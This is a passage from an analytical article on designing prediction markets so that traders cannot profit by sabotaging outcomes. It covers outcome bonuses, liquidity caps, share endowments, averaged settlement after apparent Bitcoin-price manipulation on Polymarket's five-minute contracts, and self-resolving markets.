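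Smaller stakes have the same effect on research, but they can also make the bonus unnecessary. The theorem assumes that harmful acts cost nothing, but in the earlier example hiding a bug cost the engineer $150 and raised the chance of failure by 0.25, which is $600 per unit of probability. A trader who finds the price near 1 and pushes it to zero has a gap of twice the scale. On a $300 scale that is $600, so an ordinary market never makes hiding the bug profitable. The company would lose at most $75, whether the market had 20 traders or 2,000, and the research would still be worth $48 to the first trader. This is by far the best option for a company whose engineers would have to take real risks to cause a failure. It requires a limit on each person's total position, because someone who sells, waits for the price to recover and sells again adds the two gaps together.

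Restricting the bonus to people who can affect the launch works if the company can identify them and they don't make deals with anyone else. Suppose an analyst with no bonus and no access to the code finds the price at 0.9 and pushes it to zero. Her gap is −$1,800. An engineer who found the price at 0.5 and left it there has a gap of +$1,000 from her bonus, so she wouldn't hide the bug alone. But their combined gap is −$800. Hiding the bug gains them $200 and costs $150, which leaves $50 to share. Hanson observed that saboteurs and investors struggle to find each other, but this is less reassuring when they work in the same office. If the analyst also had a bonus, the pair could never gain from a failure.

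Using fewer forecasters often loses less information than it seems to, because many of them know the same things. Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* gives an example with three people. Two have the same information and the third has different information. Each would forecast 0.7 alone, but their combined information justifies 0.9. If the company scores them separately, it pays all three equally, so it pays twice for the same information. In the ordinary market, if the launch succeeds, the first person earns $160 for moving the price to 0.7, the second earns nothing for leaving it there, and the third earns $80 for moving it to 0.9. Alignment brings the waste back, because the second person receives a bonus of $1,400, or $910 after the entry fee, although she has told the company nothing new. A company that has to pay bonuses should therefore choose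 a few people who know different things.

As with a single forecaster, existing pay can serve as the bonus. If every engineer receives $2,000 when the product ships, no single trade in a market on the $1,000 scale can give an engineer a reason to want a failure. The theorem covers only payments from the forecasting mechanism, so it doesn't rule out this approach.

### Collecting the bonus under several names

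Under an ordinary market scoring rule, a trader can't collect more by opening extra accounts. If she moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 through ten accounts, the payments between them cancel, and she receives $160 or owes $240, just as she would with one account.

A bonus for each account changes this. Someone who opens 50 accounts and leaves the price at 0.5 collects $50,000 if the launch succeeds, without contributing any information. She also has a $50,000 incentive to get the product launched, whether or not it is ready. Requiring each account to trade doesn't help, because she can raise the price slightly with one account, lower it back with the next, and keep both bonuses.

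Fake accounts can also corrupt the forecast. Without the entry fee, each account's bonus depends on the price when that account starts trading, and she can set that price herself. Suppose she believes the probability of success is 0.5. If she uses her first account to push the price from 0.5 to 1, she expects to lose $250 on that trade. But the bonus for each of her other 49 accounts rises from $1,000 to $2,000, which is worth $24,500 to her on average.

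The entry fee removes the reason to inflate the price, since an account's pay no longer depends on the price before its report. But fake accounts remain profitable, because each one that reports 0.5 still has an expected payoff of $250, or $12,500 for 50 accounts. Raising the fee to prevent this would also drive away honest forecasters who are certain of failure, because they already expect to earn nothing.

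A mechanism that protects against collusion still needs limits on who can join. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents two mechanisms under which a group of experts can't raise their expected reward by coordinating their forecasts. But someone with 50 accounts can collect 50 bonuses without coordinating anything, because each account earns the bonus regardless of its forecast.

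Shi and colleagues conclude that it may be impractical to let people join an aligned market freely, because some would join only for the subsidy. They think a market inside an organisation may be practical because the number of forecasters is naturally limited. A company can check each account against its payroll. A public platform could check passports, but it would still owe the bonus to every real person who signed up without changing the price.

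## Running a market maker when traders can change the outcome

A company that can't afford an outcome bonus for every trader can run an ordinary market with stakes too low to make causing harm worthwhile. In a logarithmic market maker, the stakes depend on the liquidity parameter b. Suppose shares in a failed launch cost p each, and a trader can guarantee that the launch fails. She buys failure shares until their price is close to 1, causes the failure and makes a profit of about b·ln(1/p). If b is 100, she makes about $69 from a starting price of 0.5 and $300 from a starting price of 0.05.

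If causing the failure would cost her $30 in effort and risk, the company can make it unprofitable by keeping b below 30/ln(1/p). Earlier examples used a week of research that moves a forecast from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. The last column of the table shows what that research is worth when b is at that limit.

| Price of failure | Profit from forcing it, b = 100 | Largest safe b if the act costs $30 | Value of the research at that b |
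|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $69 | 43 | $16 |
| 0.2 | $161 | 19 | $7 |
| 0.05 | $300 | 10 | $4 |
| 0.01 | $461 | 6.5 | $2 |

The danger is greatest when failure seems unlikely, because shares in it are cheap and a trader can buy many of them before they become expensive. With b at 100 and a price of 0.05, she can buy 294 shares for $64. At a price of 0.5, the same number would cost her $230. The company has to choose b before it knows how the price will move, so it should base b on the lowest price that shares in failure are likely to reach. That price may be very low if the project is going well.

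A market with many outcomes opens most of them at low prices, so a trader who can choose the outcome can make more money. If a company asks which of ten weeks a product will ship in and opens every week at 0.1, an engineer who can pick the week can make up to b·ln 10, or $230 when b is 100. If picking the week costs the engineer $30, b must be no more than about 13 to make it unprofitable.

The company could instead refuse any trade that takes the price of failure below a floor. With a floor of 0.2, it could set b at 19, but it couldn't tell a 20% risk from a 2% risk. It could also use quadratic scores, which pay a trader who forces an outcome (1 − p)² times the scale, so never more than the scale. At a price of 0.5, a quadratic market on a $277 scale pays $69, the same as the logarithmic market with b at 100. At a price of 0.001, the quadratic market pays $277 and the logarithmic market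 pays $691.

Most acts only make failure more likely. If the act raises its probability from p to p′, and the price was right to begin with, planning the act is worth

b × (p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))).

Hiding the bug in the earlier example raised the probability by 0.25 and cost the engineer $150. With b at 100, hiding it is worth only $13 at a price of 0.5 and $32 at a price of 0.05, so the company could safely use a much larger b.

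### Why a small b is not enough

These limits on b protect the company from a trader who plans the act before she trades. A trader who forecasts honestly but turns out to be wrong can have far more at stake. Suppose b is 43 and an engineer who sincerely expects a failure buys failure shares until their price rises from 0.5 to 0.99. She now holds about 198 of them. If the project then recovers, forcing a failure is worth up to $198 to her, more than six times what the act costs.

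The company therefore also needs to cap the number of failure shares each person can hold. A cap of 30 makes the $30 act unprofitable whatever b is, since forcing a failure adds at most $1 to the value of each share. But the cap also limits how much an honest pessimist can tell the company. With b at 43, buying 30 shares moves the price of failure from 0.5 to only 0.67. With b at 10, it moves the price to 0.95, but the company is paying very little for information.

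A small b also makes the price more sensitive to each trade. Buying 50 shares at a price of 0.5 moves it to 0.62 when b is 100 and to 0.99 when b is 10, so one careless trade can override everyone else's forecasts until another trader corrects it. Chen and Pennock describe two market makers that change b as they run. In Othman and colleagues' version, b grows with the number of shares traders have bought. This steadies the price in a busy market, but it also raises the reward for sabotage as trading grows, so a company worried about sabotage would need to cap b. In the other, b shrinks over time to get bluffing traders to reveal their information eventually. A shrinking b suits a project whose failure becomes unlikely near the end.

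### When honest work already pays

Ordinary pay gives employees something to lose by slacking. In a 2017 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Di examined whether this is enough to protect a two-round market from its own traders. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) extended the analysis to four rounds in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*.

In the two-round model, Alice and Bob spend two weeks on a project. Each week, they each either work hard or slack, then trade in a market with quadratic scores. The project's probability of success is the share of the work they did properly, weighted by how much each of them matters. If they matter equally, each week of hard work by either person adds 0.25 to that probability. Working hard also brings an immediate payoff outside the market, which is positive if pay and recognition outweigh the effort and negative if they don't.

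If the payoff is large enough, both workers work hard in both weeks and move the price to 1, meaning certain success, whatever the opening price was. With equal influence and the $1,000 scale, the threshold is $62.50 a week, which is the most a worker could earn from the market by slacking for a week. In this worst case, the price is already 1, and a worker who slacks for one week lowers the true probability to 0.75 and earns $1,000 × 0.25² = $62.50 by correcting the price.

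If working hard has a net cost, both traders slack throughout and report that failure is certain. (The proof holds only if the cost exceeds the same threshold and Alice has less than a third of the influence.) The forecast is accurate, but the company's own pay scheme caused the failure. Di and colleagues call the market incentive compatible here as well, because the reports are honest and nobody's effort has changed.

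The market misleads the company when working hard brings neither a gain nor a loss. In the paper's example, the workers have equal influence and the price opens at 0.75. Alice slacks in both weeks and Bob works in both, so the true probability of success is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.88, Alice 0.69 and Bob 0.81, so the company's final estimate is 0.81.

The $62.50 threshold is too low if a worker plans both weeks at once. In the equations, each trade is valued at the probability the worker expects when she makes it, and her later choice of effort ignores the shares she already holds. Suppose working hard is worth $65 a week and the price opens at 0.9. If Alice works hard in both weeks and moves the price to 1, she expects $140, with $130 from the work and $10 from the market. If she slacks in both weeks while Bob works, the probability of success is 0.5, and she expects $160 if she moves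 the price to 0.5 in the first week and then stops trading. For this plan to earn no more than working hard at every opening price, working hard would have to be worth at least $125 a week, twice the published threshold.

The same pattern appears in the four-round version when hard work pays enough, though Di and colleagues don't work out how much is enough. They simulated longer projects but judged the results inconclusive. The proofs also don't cover the logarithmic rule, because the traders report probabilities of 0 and 1, which can lead to infinite losses under that rule. It is still reasonable to advise a company to check that an employee loses more by neglecting the project from start to finish than she could make by betting on its failure.

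### Two traders who also decide the outcome

Sometimes traders help decide the outcome they are betting on. Students have traded on the share of favourable ratings that they and their classmates would give an instructor. On Augur, a decentralised prediction platform, people who vote to settle a market can also bet on it. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) models both cases with two people who trade and then vote.

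As in the game described earlier, Alice trades first from a price of 0.5, Bob trades next, and each share pays the average of their votes. Here each of them also has a private opinion, 0 or 1, and there is a known probability that Bob doesn't trade, in which case he votes for his private opinion.

Suppose Alice has raised the price to p and will vote 1. If Bob trades, he can push the price to 1 and vote with her, or move it back to 0.5 and vote against her. Under the logarithmic rule, these choices pay him, for each unit of b,

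−ln p if he agrees with her, and

−ln 2 − ½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p) if he opposes her.

They are equal when p = 4(1 − p), which gives a price of 0.8. He votes with Alice below that price and against her above it. When she lowers the price instead, the threshold is 0.2. The table also covers the quadratic rule and the spherical rule, which pays the probability reported for the actual outcome divided by √(r² + (1 − r)²).

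| Rule | Thresholds | Alice's share of the profit | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.2 and 0.8 | 68% | 32% |
| Quadratic | 0.25 and 0.75 | 75% | 25% |
| Spherical | 0.2725 and 0.7275 | 78% | 22% |

If Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice stops trading exactly at a threshold, and the two collude without needing to talk. Together they take the most the market maker can lose. When b is 100, Alice gets $47 and Bob gets $22.

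### When Alice's price becomes informative

If Bob is very likely to stay out, Alice does better by forecasting his honest vote. Take the quadratic rule, and suppose she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that Bob's opinion is 0. (Chakraborty and Das call this chance q₀.) Let π be the probability that he stays out. She has two plans worth considering:

- She can stop at 0.75 and keep his vote if he trades. Her expected profit is 0.1875 − 0.0625π.
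- She can report the average vote she really expects, (1 + 0.75π)/2. For large π this is above 0.75, so Bob will vote against her if he trades. Her expected profit is (0.375π)².

The second plan is better only when π is above about 0.954. If Bob has a 10% chance of trading, Alice still stops at 0.75, although she expects the average vote to be about 0.89. If he has a 2% chance, she reports her actual expectation, about 0.87. Even a 10% chance that a second voter will trade is therefore enough to stop the price from reflecting her forecast.

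The switching point depends on the rule and on how well Alice can guess Bob's opinion. Under the logarithmic rule, it is lowest when she has no idea what he thinks, at a 0.8 probability that he stays out. Under the quadratic rule, if she knows equally little, she switches only if he is certain to stay out. This favors the logarithmic rule when voters know little about each other, though four in five potential partners must still stay away before she switches.

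Under collusion, Alice's price is one of two preset numbers, so it reveals only which way she thinks Bob leans. The final price matches the outcome exactly if Bob trades and stays at the preset number if he doesn't. A company that judges its market by how often the final price is right would therefore rate it highest when both voters traded and colluded.

When Alice reports her real expectation, anyone who knows π can calculate her belief about Bob from the price. For example, a price of 0.8675 with π at 0.98 means she gives him a 0.75 chance of voting 1. If her own opinion influenced that belief, they can work out her opinion too, even if she votes against it. But if Bob trades, nobody learns his opinion, because her price has already determined his vote.

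Alice sometimes votes honestly. If both opinions start out equally likely and each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right, her own opinion is her best guide to Bob's. She therefore guesses that he agrees with her and votes as she would have without a market.

### More voters, and a price for dishonest votes

Chakraborty and Das also sketch the case where other people vote but don't trade. Bob can no longer be sure of the final average, so his own opinion affects what he expects from agreeing with Alice. If he is likely to trade, Alice again chooses a threshold, but there is now one for each opinion he might hold. His response reveals his opinion, but her price still doesn't reveal hers. If he is unlikely to trade, her price reflects her honest expectation and determines what he does, so his opinion stays hidden.

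Adding voters also reduces how much each vote affects the value of a share. With two voters, changing one vote changes the value of every share by 50 cents. With 100 voters, the change is one cent, so someone with 200 shares gains only $2 by voting dishonestly.

Traders without a vote matter less. Those who trade before Alice only change the price she starts from, and those who trade after Bob change nothing for him or Alice. Traders who come between Alice and Bob are harder to analyse, and the model leaves them out.

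The model assumes that voters lose nothing by voting dishonestly, which makes collusion look easier than it would be in most companies. On the $1,000 quadratic scale, Bob earns 1,000 × (0.75 − p) more by agreeing with Alice at price p than by opposing her. If voting against his opinion would cost him $100 in reputation or discomfort, she can be sure of his vote only by stopping at 0.65. If it would cost him $250, she can't buy a dishonest vote from him at any price above 0.5. A company can get the same protection by reducing the scale, which will often be easier than keeping nearly all of the voters out of the market.

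### Giving traders shares in success

A company can also let its traders bet on success but not against it. It first gives every trader some free success shares, so that pessimists have something to sell. A trader may buy more shares or sell hers back to the market maker, but she may not sell more than she has. If the company also offers failure shares, it subtracts her failure shares from her success shares and doesn't let the result go below zero.

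Her payment gap is then never negative. If she sells everything, she has a fixed sum of money and no financial stake in the outcome. If she keeps any shares, she earns more if the project succeeds. The limit on selling rules out the net bets on failure that lead pessimists to hinder the project in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model.

Planning the failure in advance doesn't help her either. Suppose the price is 0.5, b is 100 and she has 50 shares. If she does nothing and success is as likely as the price suggests, she expects $25. If she sells all her shares and then wrecks the launch, she gets about $22, the same as if she had sold them and left the launch alone.

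The free shares work like an outcome bonus, so they don't change the best forecast of a risk-neutral trader who trades only once. If the price is above her own probability of success, she sells until the two are equal or she runs out of shares. To move the price from p to a lower price r, she must sell

b × ln(p(1 − r) / (r(1 − p)))

shares. With b at 100 and a price of 0.5, selling 50 shares lowers the price only to about 0.38. Reaching 0.1 takes about 220. The company would see the same price of 0.38 from a lone pessimist who thinks the launch has a 30% chance and from one who knows that it can't succeed.

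| Free shares per trader | Lowest price from 0.5 | Lowest price from 0.9 | Cost of the shares for 20 traders if the launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.85 | $1,000 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.77 | $2,000 |
| 220 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $4,400 |
| 440 | 0.01 | 0.10 | $8,800 |

The fourth column leaves out the market maker's own loss, which is at most $69 if the price opened at 0.5. The third column matters most when optimistic colleagues have pushed the price up and only one engineer knows about a serious fault. She can barely move the price with 50 shares, but with 220 she can bring it down to 0.5, which should at least make a manager ask what happened.

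Pessimists can move the price further together. If five of them each sell 50 shares, the price falls from 0.5 to 0.08. Small endowments therefore work well when many people have the bad news, but badly when only one person does. Di and colleagues see a similar drawback in the trade limits that Huang and Shoham proposed to counter another kind of manipulation, because the limits may keep traders from revealing everything they know.

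Reducing b lets a trader move the price more with the same number of free shares. With b at 20, she can move it from 0.5 to 0.1 by selling 44 shares, but her reward for research also falls to a fifth of what it was. The total cost still grows with the number of traders, which the overpayment result shows is unavoidable for any aligned mechanism that keeps a fixed reward for honesty. The endowment lets the company spend less, but a lone pessimist with very bad news can't lower the price all the way to her estimate.

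Free shares also have two weaknesses in common with other outcome bonuses. Risk-averse traders will sell some of their shares, which pushes the price too low, and the company must check identities to keep out fake accounts.

### Hanson's version

Hanson proposed nearly the same arrangement in his chapter of the volume edited by Hahn and Tetlock. Some employees may have nothing to lose if a project is late, so any bet they made against it finishing on time would be dangerous. He suggested giving them a bonus for finishing on time, which is equivalent to an endowment of shares, and letting them trade it down to zero or up without limit.

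His scheme is cheaper because it starts from the interest each employee already has. The employee in his earlier example, who had her reputation at stake, could safely hold 100 shares that pay out if the project is late. In a logarithmic market with b at 100, that would let her lower the price of finishing on time from 0.5 to 0.27, as far as someone with 100 free shares could, and the company would pay nothing for it.

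Hanson wants investigators to see trading records, but those records help only when someone suspects sabotage. The limit on selling doesn't depend on detection, so it is better suited to acts that are hard to notice, such as keeping silent about a bug.

### Sabotage that the trader later repairs

A ban on betting against success doesn't stop a trader who can create a setback and then undo it. Suppose success is trading at 0.9, b is 100 and an engineer has 50 free shares. She sells them all for about $44, then breaks something that everyone will notice. Her worried colleagues sell until the price falls to 0.3. She buys 50 shares back for about $18 and fixes the fault. She has made $26 and again holds 50 shares in a launch that is likely to succeed. She never held a bet against the launch, but the company lost time and the colleagues who sold in good faith lost money.

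Allowing each engineer only one trade prevents this, because she can't buy back what she sold. But it also stops her from correcting her forecast when she learns something new. A company that wants updated forecasts could instead make staff wait between trades for longer than they could plausibly keep a fault going. This would make the scheme harder to carry out, but the price would also take longer to reflect real problems.

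## Settling on a quantity that forecasters cannot move

Outcome bonuses and trading limits change how much a forecaster gains from a bad outcome, but the principal can also change what the payment depends on. Suppose a health agency wants forecasts of the flu season and offers a contract that pays $1 for each flu admission. Hospital staff who hold 100 contracts on their own hospital earn $100 for each extra admission they record, so they have a reason to write "flu" on doubtful cases. If the contract instead pays $1 for each admission in the average across 50 hospitals, an extra record raises the average by only 0.02 and earns them $2, and few people would falsify a record for that amount. The agency can still learn what it wants to know from the average, because flu admissions in neighbouring hospitals rise and fall together.

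By the earlier test for harmful acts, a payment is safe if every act open to a forecaster satisfies

g × x < c,

where g is the size of her payment gap, x is the shift in the probability of the outcome that settles the payment, and c is the cost of the act. (If a contract pays in proportion to a quantity, g is the payment per unit and x is the shift in units.) The principal now chooses the settlement outcome to make x small or c large.

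A stand-in that doesn't track the event perfectly weakens the reward for research. Suppose it disagrees with the event 10% of the time, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who gives the event a probability of p will report 0.1 + 0.8p for the stand-in, and the principal can calculate p from that report. But new information now moves her report only 0.8 times as far, which under the quadratic rule multiplies the value of research by 0.8², or 0.64. The week of research that was worth $160 in earlier examples is now worth about $102.

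### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

One of Polymarket's contracts pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single price reading at the end of the window. A data service called Chainlink compiled this reading from many exchanges. A trader who held the contract could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to raise the reading. Dai, Jia and Yu model this tactic in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* and look for it in trading records.

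In the model, Bitcoin is truly worth either σ more or σ less than its starting price, with equal chances. Four things then happen:

1. Someone buys the contract. This is usually an ordinary trader, but with some probability it is a manipulator.
2. Someone trades Bitcoin. With probability π this person knows its true value, and otherwise they buy or sell at random.
3. Just before the close, a second Bitcoin order may arrive. If the manipulator holds the contract, she decides whether to buy. If not, the order comes from the same mix of traders as before.
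4. The contract settles on the Bitcoin price plus some noise.

Bitcoin dealers see each order but not who sent it, and they set prices to break even on average. A manipulator with an "up" contract does nothing if the first Bitcoin order was a purchase, because she is already winning. If it was a sale, she buys. With the paper's illustrative values (σ = 1 and π = 0.3), her purchase raises the chance that the contract pays $1 from zero to 0.37. It costs her $0.27, because she pays more for the Bitcoin than it is worth on average. So g × x is greater than c, and the push is worthwhile.

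She enters only about 4% of the time, though. If she entered more often, dealers would expect late purchases to be hers and would raise their prices less after them. They already do this to some extent, which hurts ordinary buyers of the contract. After an early sale, a genuine late purchase no longer brings the price all the way back, so a contract that costs $0.50 has only a 0.47 probability of paying out. The closing price also becomes a worse guide to what Bitcoin is worth.

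### What changed after the launch

Polymarket's launch of the five-minute contract on 12 February 2026 created a natural experiment. Dai and colleagues used records from Binance, the largest crypto exchange, to compare the eight weeks after the launch with July to early October 2025, before Polymarket had introduced its fifteen-minute and four-hour contracts. They measured net order flow, the value of purchases minus the value of sales, in each ten-second slice of the window. Relative to the earlier part of the window, the flow in the last ten seconds was about 50% larger after the launch than before. The price also moved about 15% more in those seconds.

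The jump was largest where pushing the price could decide the result. In the roughly 6% of windows where the contract still traded between $0.40 and $0.60 ten seconds before the end, the jump was about 3.9 times as large as in the rest. Within ten seconds after the close, the price reversed about a quarter of the late movement in these near-even windows and about a tenth in the others. No such reversal occurred before the launch. If traders had been acting on real news, the price move would have lasted longer.

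To find out whether the pushes worked, Dai and colleagues divided the order flow in the last ten seconds of each window by its typical size earlier in the same window. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. In normal windows, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning ten seconds before the end lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it, which shows that large late orders often changed the result. A large order moves the price whatever the reason for it, so these loss rates don't show that anyone intended to change the result, and the reversals are better evidence of intent.

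### Who gained and who lost

Every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profits of each account, or wallet. They called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, while market makers lost only $0.6 million, probably because they withdrew many of their offers before close finishes. Market makers earned $3.1 million in normal windows.

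The rule selects wallets by their profits, so some may belong to people who were lucky or well informed rather than manipulators. The total also depends on the cutoffs, and ranged from $4.1 million to $10.0 million across the 20 combinations that Dai and colleagues tried. They could not match wallets to Bitcoin trades because the Binance records give the price, size and direction of each trade but do not identify the trader. The profits exclude fees and any losses on the Bitcoin trades, so the manipulators' net earnings are unknown.

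However, there was a clear incentive to push the price. In windows with an upward push, the 821 wallets together held about 8,800 more "up" contracts than "down" contracts at the close, and net Bitcoin purchases in the last ten seconds were about $1.7 million. If a push raises the chance of winning by 0.33, as in the nearly decided windows, it is worth 8,800 × 0.33, or about $2,900. The push is then profitable if buying and reselling the Bitcoin loses less than 0.17% of its value.

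Hedging is the most plausible innocent explanation, but the evidence counts against it. A market maker who has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. But once one side is almost certain to win, small price changes barely affect the contract's value, so there is little to hedge, and late orders still overturned many such windows. Market makers also built up their positions throughout the window, while nearly all the net Bitcoin buying came at the end. The most convincing objection is the size of the purchases. Market makers had sold only about 1,350 more "up" contracts than they held, so they could lose about $1,400 at most, and hedging that loss would not require $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

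### Longer windows and averaged prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled on the same kind of reading, but it attracted far less late trading. Order flow in the last ten seconds rose by about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. Trading programs may be more active at quarter hours anyway, so Dai and colleagues compared quarter-hour closes with other five-minute marks, before and after the contract's launch in October 2025. Low stakes can't explain the difference, because this was the most heavily traded of Polymarket's short Bitcoin contracts at the time.

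In the model, a push can decide the result only if earlier purchases and sales have almost cancelled out, which becomes less likely as more people trade. With π at 0.3, the probability of this is 0.5 after one order, 0.15 after ten and 0.01 after fifty.

Polymarket itself tested another remedy, settling these contracts on average prices. It announced the change in July 2026, a month after the first version of the study appeared, and from 14 August the five-minute contract used a 60-second average. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much, so a manipulator has to push six times as hard or hold the price up for the whole minute.

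| | Single reading, Feb–Apr | Single reading, May–Aug | 60-second average, Aug–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra order flow in the last ten seconds | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Extra price movement in the last ten seconds | 15% | 7% | None detectable |
| How often a strong favourite lost when large late orders went against it | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| How often a strong favourite lost in normal windows | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

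The first two rows compare each period with 2025, before the launch. A strong favourite is a side with at least a 90% chance, measured 10 seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.

In the 79 days before the switch, 921 wallets met the definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days from 14 August, the same wallets made $8,000 in such windows, and only 323 of them traded at all. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a group chosen for its past profits usually does worse later, even if nothing else changes. But the figures in the table, which don't depend on the choice of wallets, also point to a sharp fall in manipulation.

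Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute. Some order flow moved earlier, but it was not concentrated in the near-even windows. In the windows with the largest flows over the full minute, about as much money changed hands between traders as in normal windows. Averaging may have reduced trading, which was more than a third lower per contract after the switch, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

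### Benchmarks made from many trades

Banks and commodity traders have long faced the same problem with benchmarks, which are published figures that determine payments on other contracts. The interest rate LIBOR was one of the most important benchmarks before its manipulation became a scandal. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak ask how an administrator should combine the prices of individual trades when some traders profit from moving the result. Their summary for the World Economic Forum, *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), describes how oil traders reportedly offered a small amount of oil at a loss to push down the published price, then bought shiploads at that price.

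A simplified version of the problem shows why it is hard to solve. Suppose a trader's other contracts pay her R dollars for every dollar that the benchmark rises. She buys q barrels of oil, and the administrator gives her trade a weight of w in the benchmark. If she overpays by d dollars a barrel, she loses qd on the purchase and gains Rwd on her other contracts. Overpaying is unprofitable only if

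Rw < q,

so the weight must be less than q/R. Since the weights have to add up to 1, the administrator can make every trade safe only if more than R barrels change hands in total. Suppose ten trades of 20,000 barrels each determine the benchmark, and a trader has other contracts on a million barrels. Each trade's weight must then be below 0.02, and ten such weights add up to less than 0.2. LIBOR was in this position, because a small market in bank loans determined payments on a vastly larger market in interest rate swaps.

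Duffie and Dworczak look for the weights on trades that make the benchmark most accurate once traders have responded to them. The best weights allow some manipulation even when the administrator could prevent it all, because preventing all of it would waste too much information from honest trades. Small trades should get almost no weight, since they are cheap to distort. Weights should rise with size and then level off, so that a bank with a huge stake can't dominate the result. But levelling off gives traders a reason to split one large trade into several. If the administrator can't detect or deter this, the best linear unbiased benchmark weights every trade in proportion to its size.

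*From Means to Medians* (2025) finds that averaging is a good way to combine prices when distorting a price costs more the further someone moves it. But when most of the cost lies in being able to tamper with a price at all, a manipulator who has paid it can move the price a long way, so the administrator should discard the highest and lowest prices. The larger this fixed cost, the more prices the administrator should discard, and in the extreme only the median is left.

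Combining data sources helps only if a manipulator has to pay separately to move each one. Chainlink already took the median of its sources when manipulators were targeting Polymarket's five-minute contract, but this gave little protection. Arbitrage quickly brings prices on other exchanges into line with Binance's, so moving the price on one exchange moves it on all of them.

### Settling on a later forecast

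Some questions have no outcome that anyone can check, such as what would have happened under a different policy. For these, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose using a later forecaster's report in place of the outcome. Their market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and post their own.
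2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Each earlier forecaster earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one, and loses money for moving it away.

If a forecaster moves the probability from r₀ to r₁ and the final forecast is f, she receives

b × (f ln(r₁/r₀) + (1 − f) ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀))).

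With b at $100, a forecaster who moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns $25 if the final forecast is 0.9 and loses $17 if it is 0.4.

The design also works for observable events, where it could remove one reason for sabotage. An engineer who bets that a launch will fail gains nothing by wrecking it after the market closes, because the final forecast has already fixed her payment. But she can still profit if she does the damage while the market is open and later forecasters notice it.

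She can also try to mislead the people who forecast after her. Her expected payment is higher when the final forecast is confident as well as close to her own, so she may exaggerate in the hope that others will follow. The remedy is to have enough people with their own information forecast after her. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are needed. If each person has a yes-or-no hint that is right 70% of the time, six are enough. The hints could instead come in four grades, from a strong no to a strong yes, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when the answer is yes and the reverse when it is no. A forecaster can then exaggerate more subtly, by passing off a weak hint as a strong one, and the formula requires 53 later forecasters. To score 20 people on average, the company would have to recruit about 73.

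The proof that honesty is an equilibrium also relies on five assumptions:

1. Forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and they all know this about each other.
2. They start from the same beliefs, and they all know this too.
3. Different information leads to different beliefs, so people can work out what a forecaster knows from her report.
4. Each person's information is independent of everyone else's, once the true answer is given.
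5. Everyone knows at least a minimum amount, and nobody's information is close to conclusive.

Colleagues who hear the same rumours violate the fourth assumption. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered using such a market to settle whether one claim is relevant to another, and concluded that it can't guarantee honesty without the second assumption. Even if all five assumptions hold, honest forecasting isn't the only equilibrium. For example, everyone may post the market's opening forecast, whatever they believe and whatever others have posted. They then earn nothing from their scores, which is less than they would expect if everyone were honest, but no one can do better by being honest alone.

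There is little evidence of how these markets perform in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted the result correctly for 75% of them. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy is not evidence of how people behave when they know their payment depends only on a later forecast. A company worried about sabotage should treat this design as experimental.

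### Events with no safe stand-in

Settling on an average works for Bitcoin prices and flu admissions because the average combines many readings or many people's actions. An attack or a product launch happens once, and one person may be able to decide the outcome. Any result of the event, such as the number of casualties or first-week sales, will change when that person acts. Paying only for forecasts that stayed hidden doesn't help either, because a saboteur can cause the outcome without anyone else seeing the forecast.

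A company may still find something that influences the launch instead of resulting from it, such as an outside supplier's delivery date for a part. Its engineers can't easily change that date, so the company can safely pay them to forecast it. But their forecasts will cover only delays that the supplier causes. If an engineer is hiding a bug, forecasts of the delivery date won't reveal it, because her work doesn't affect that date. To learn about the bug, the company has to pay for forecasts of the launch itself, using low stakes or an outcome bonus to protect the launch.

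## When the forecast decides what the principal does

An outside consultant can't hide a bug or delay a release, but she can still ruin a launch with bad advice. If a company asks her how likely a launch is to succeed on each possible date and picks the date with the highest forecast, she in effect picks the date. The company then pays her according to how well she predicted a result she helped bring about.

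Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Suppose an autumn launch has a 0.5 chance of success and a spring launch has a 0.25 chance. The company pays 1 plus the logarithm, to base 10, of the probability that the consultant gave to whatever happens. If she is honest, the company launches in autumn and she expects

1 + log 0.5 = 0.70.

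If she instead gives autumn a 0.2 chance and is honest about spring, the company launches in spring and she expects

1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = 0.756.

Her lie halves the chance of success, and without an autumn launch nobody can disprove it.

### Honesty about the chosen action only

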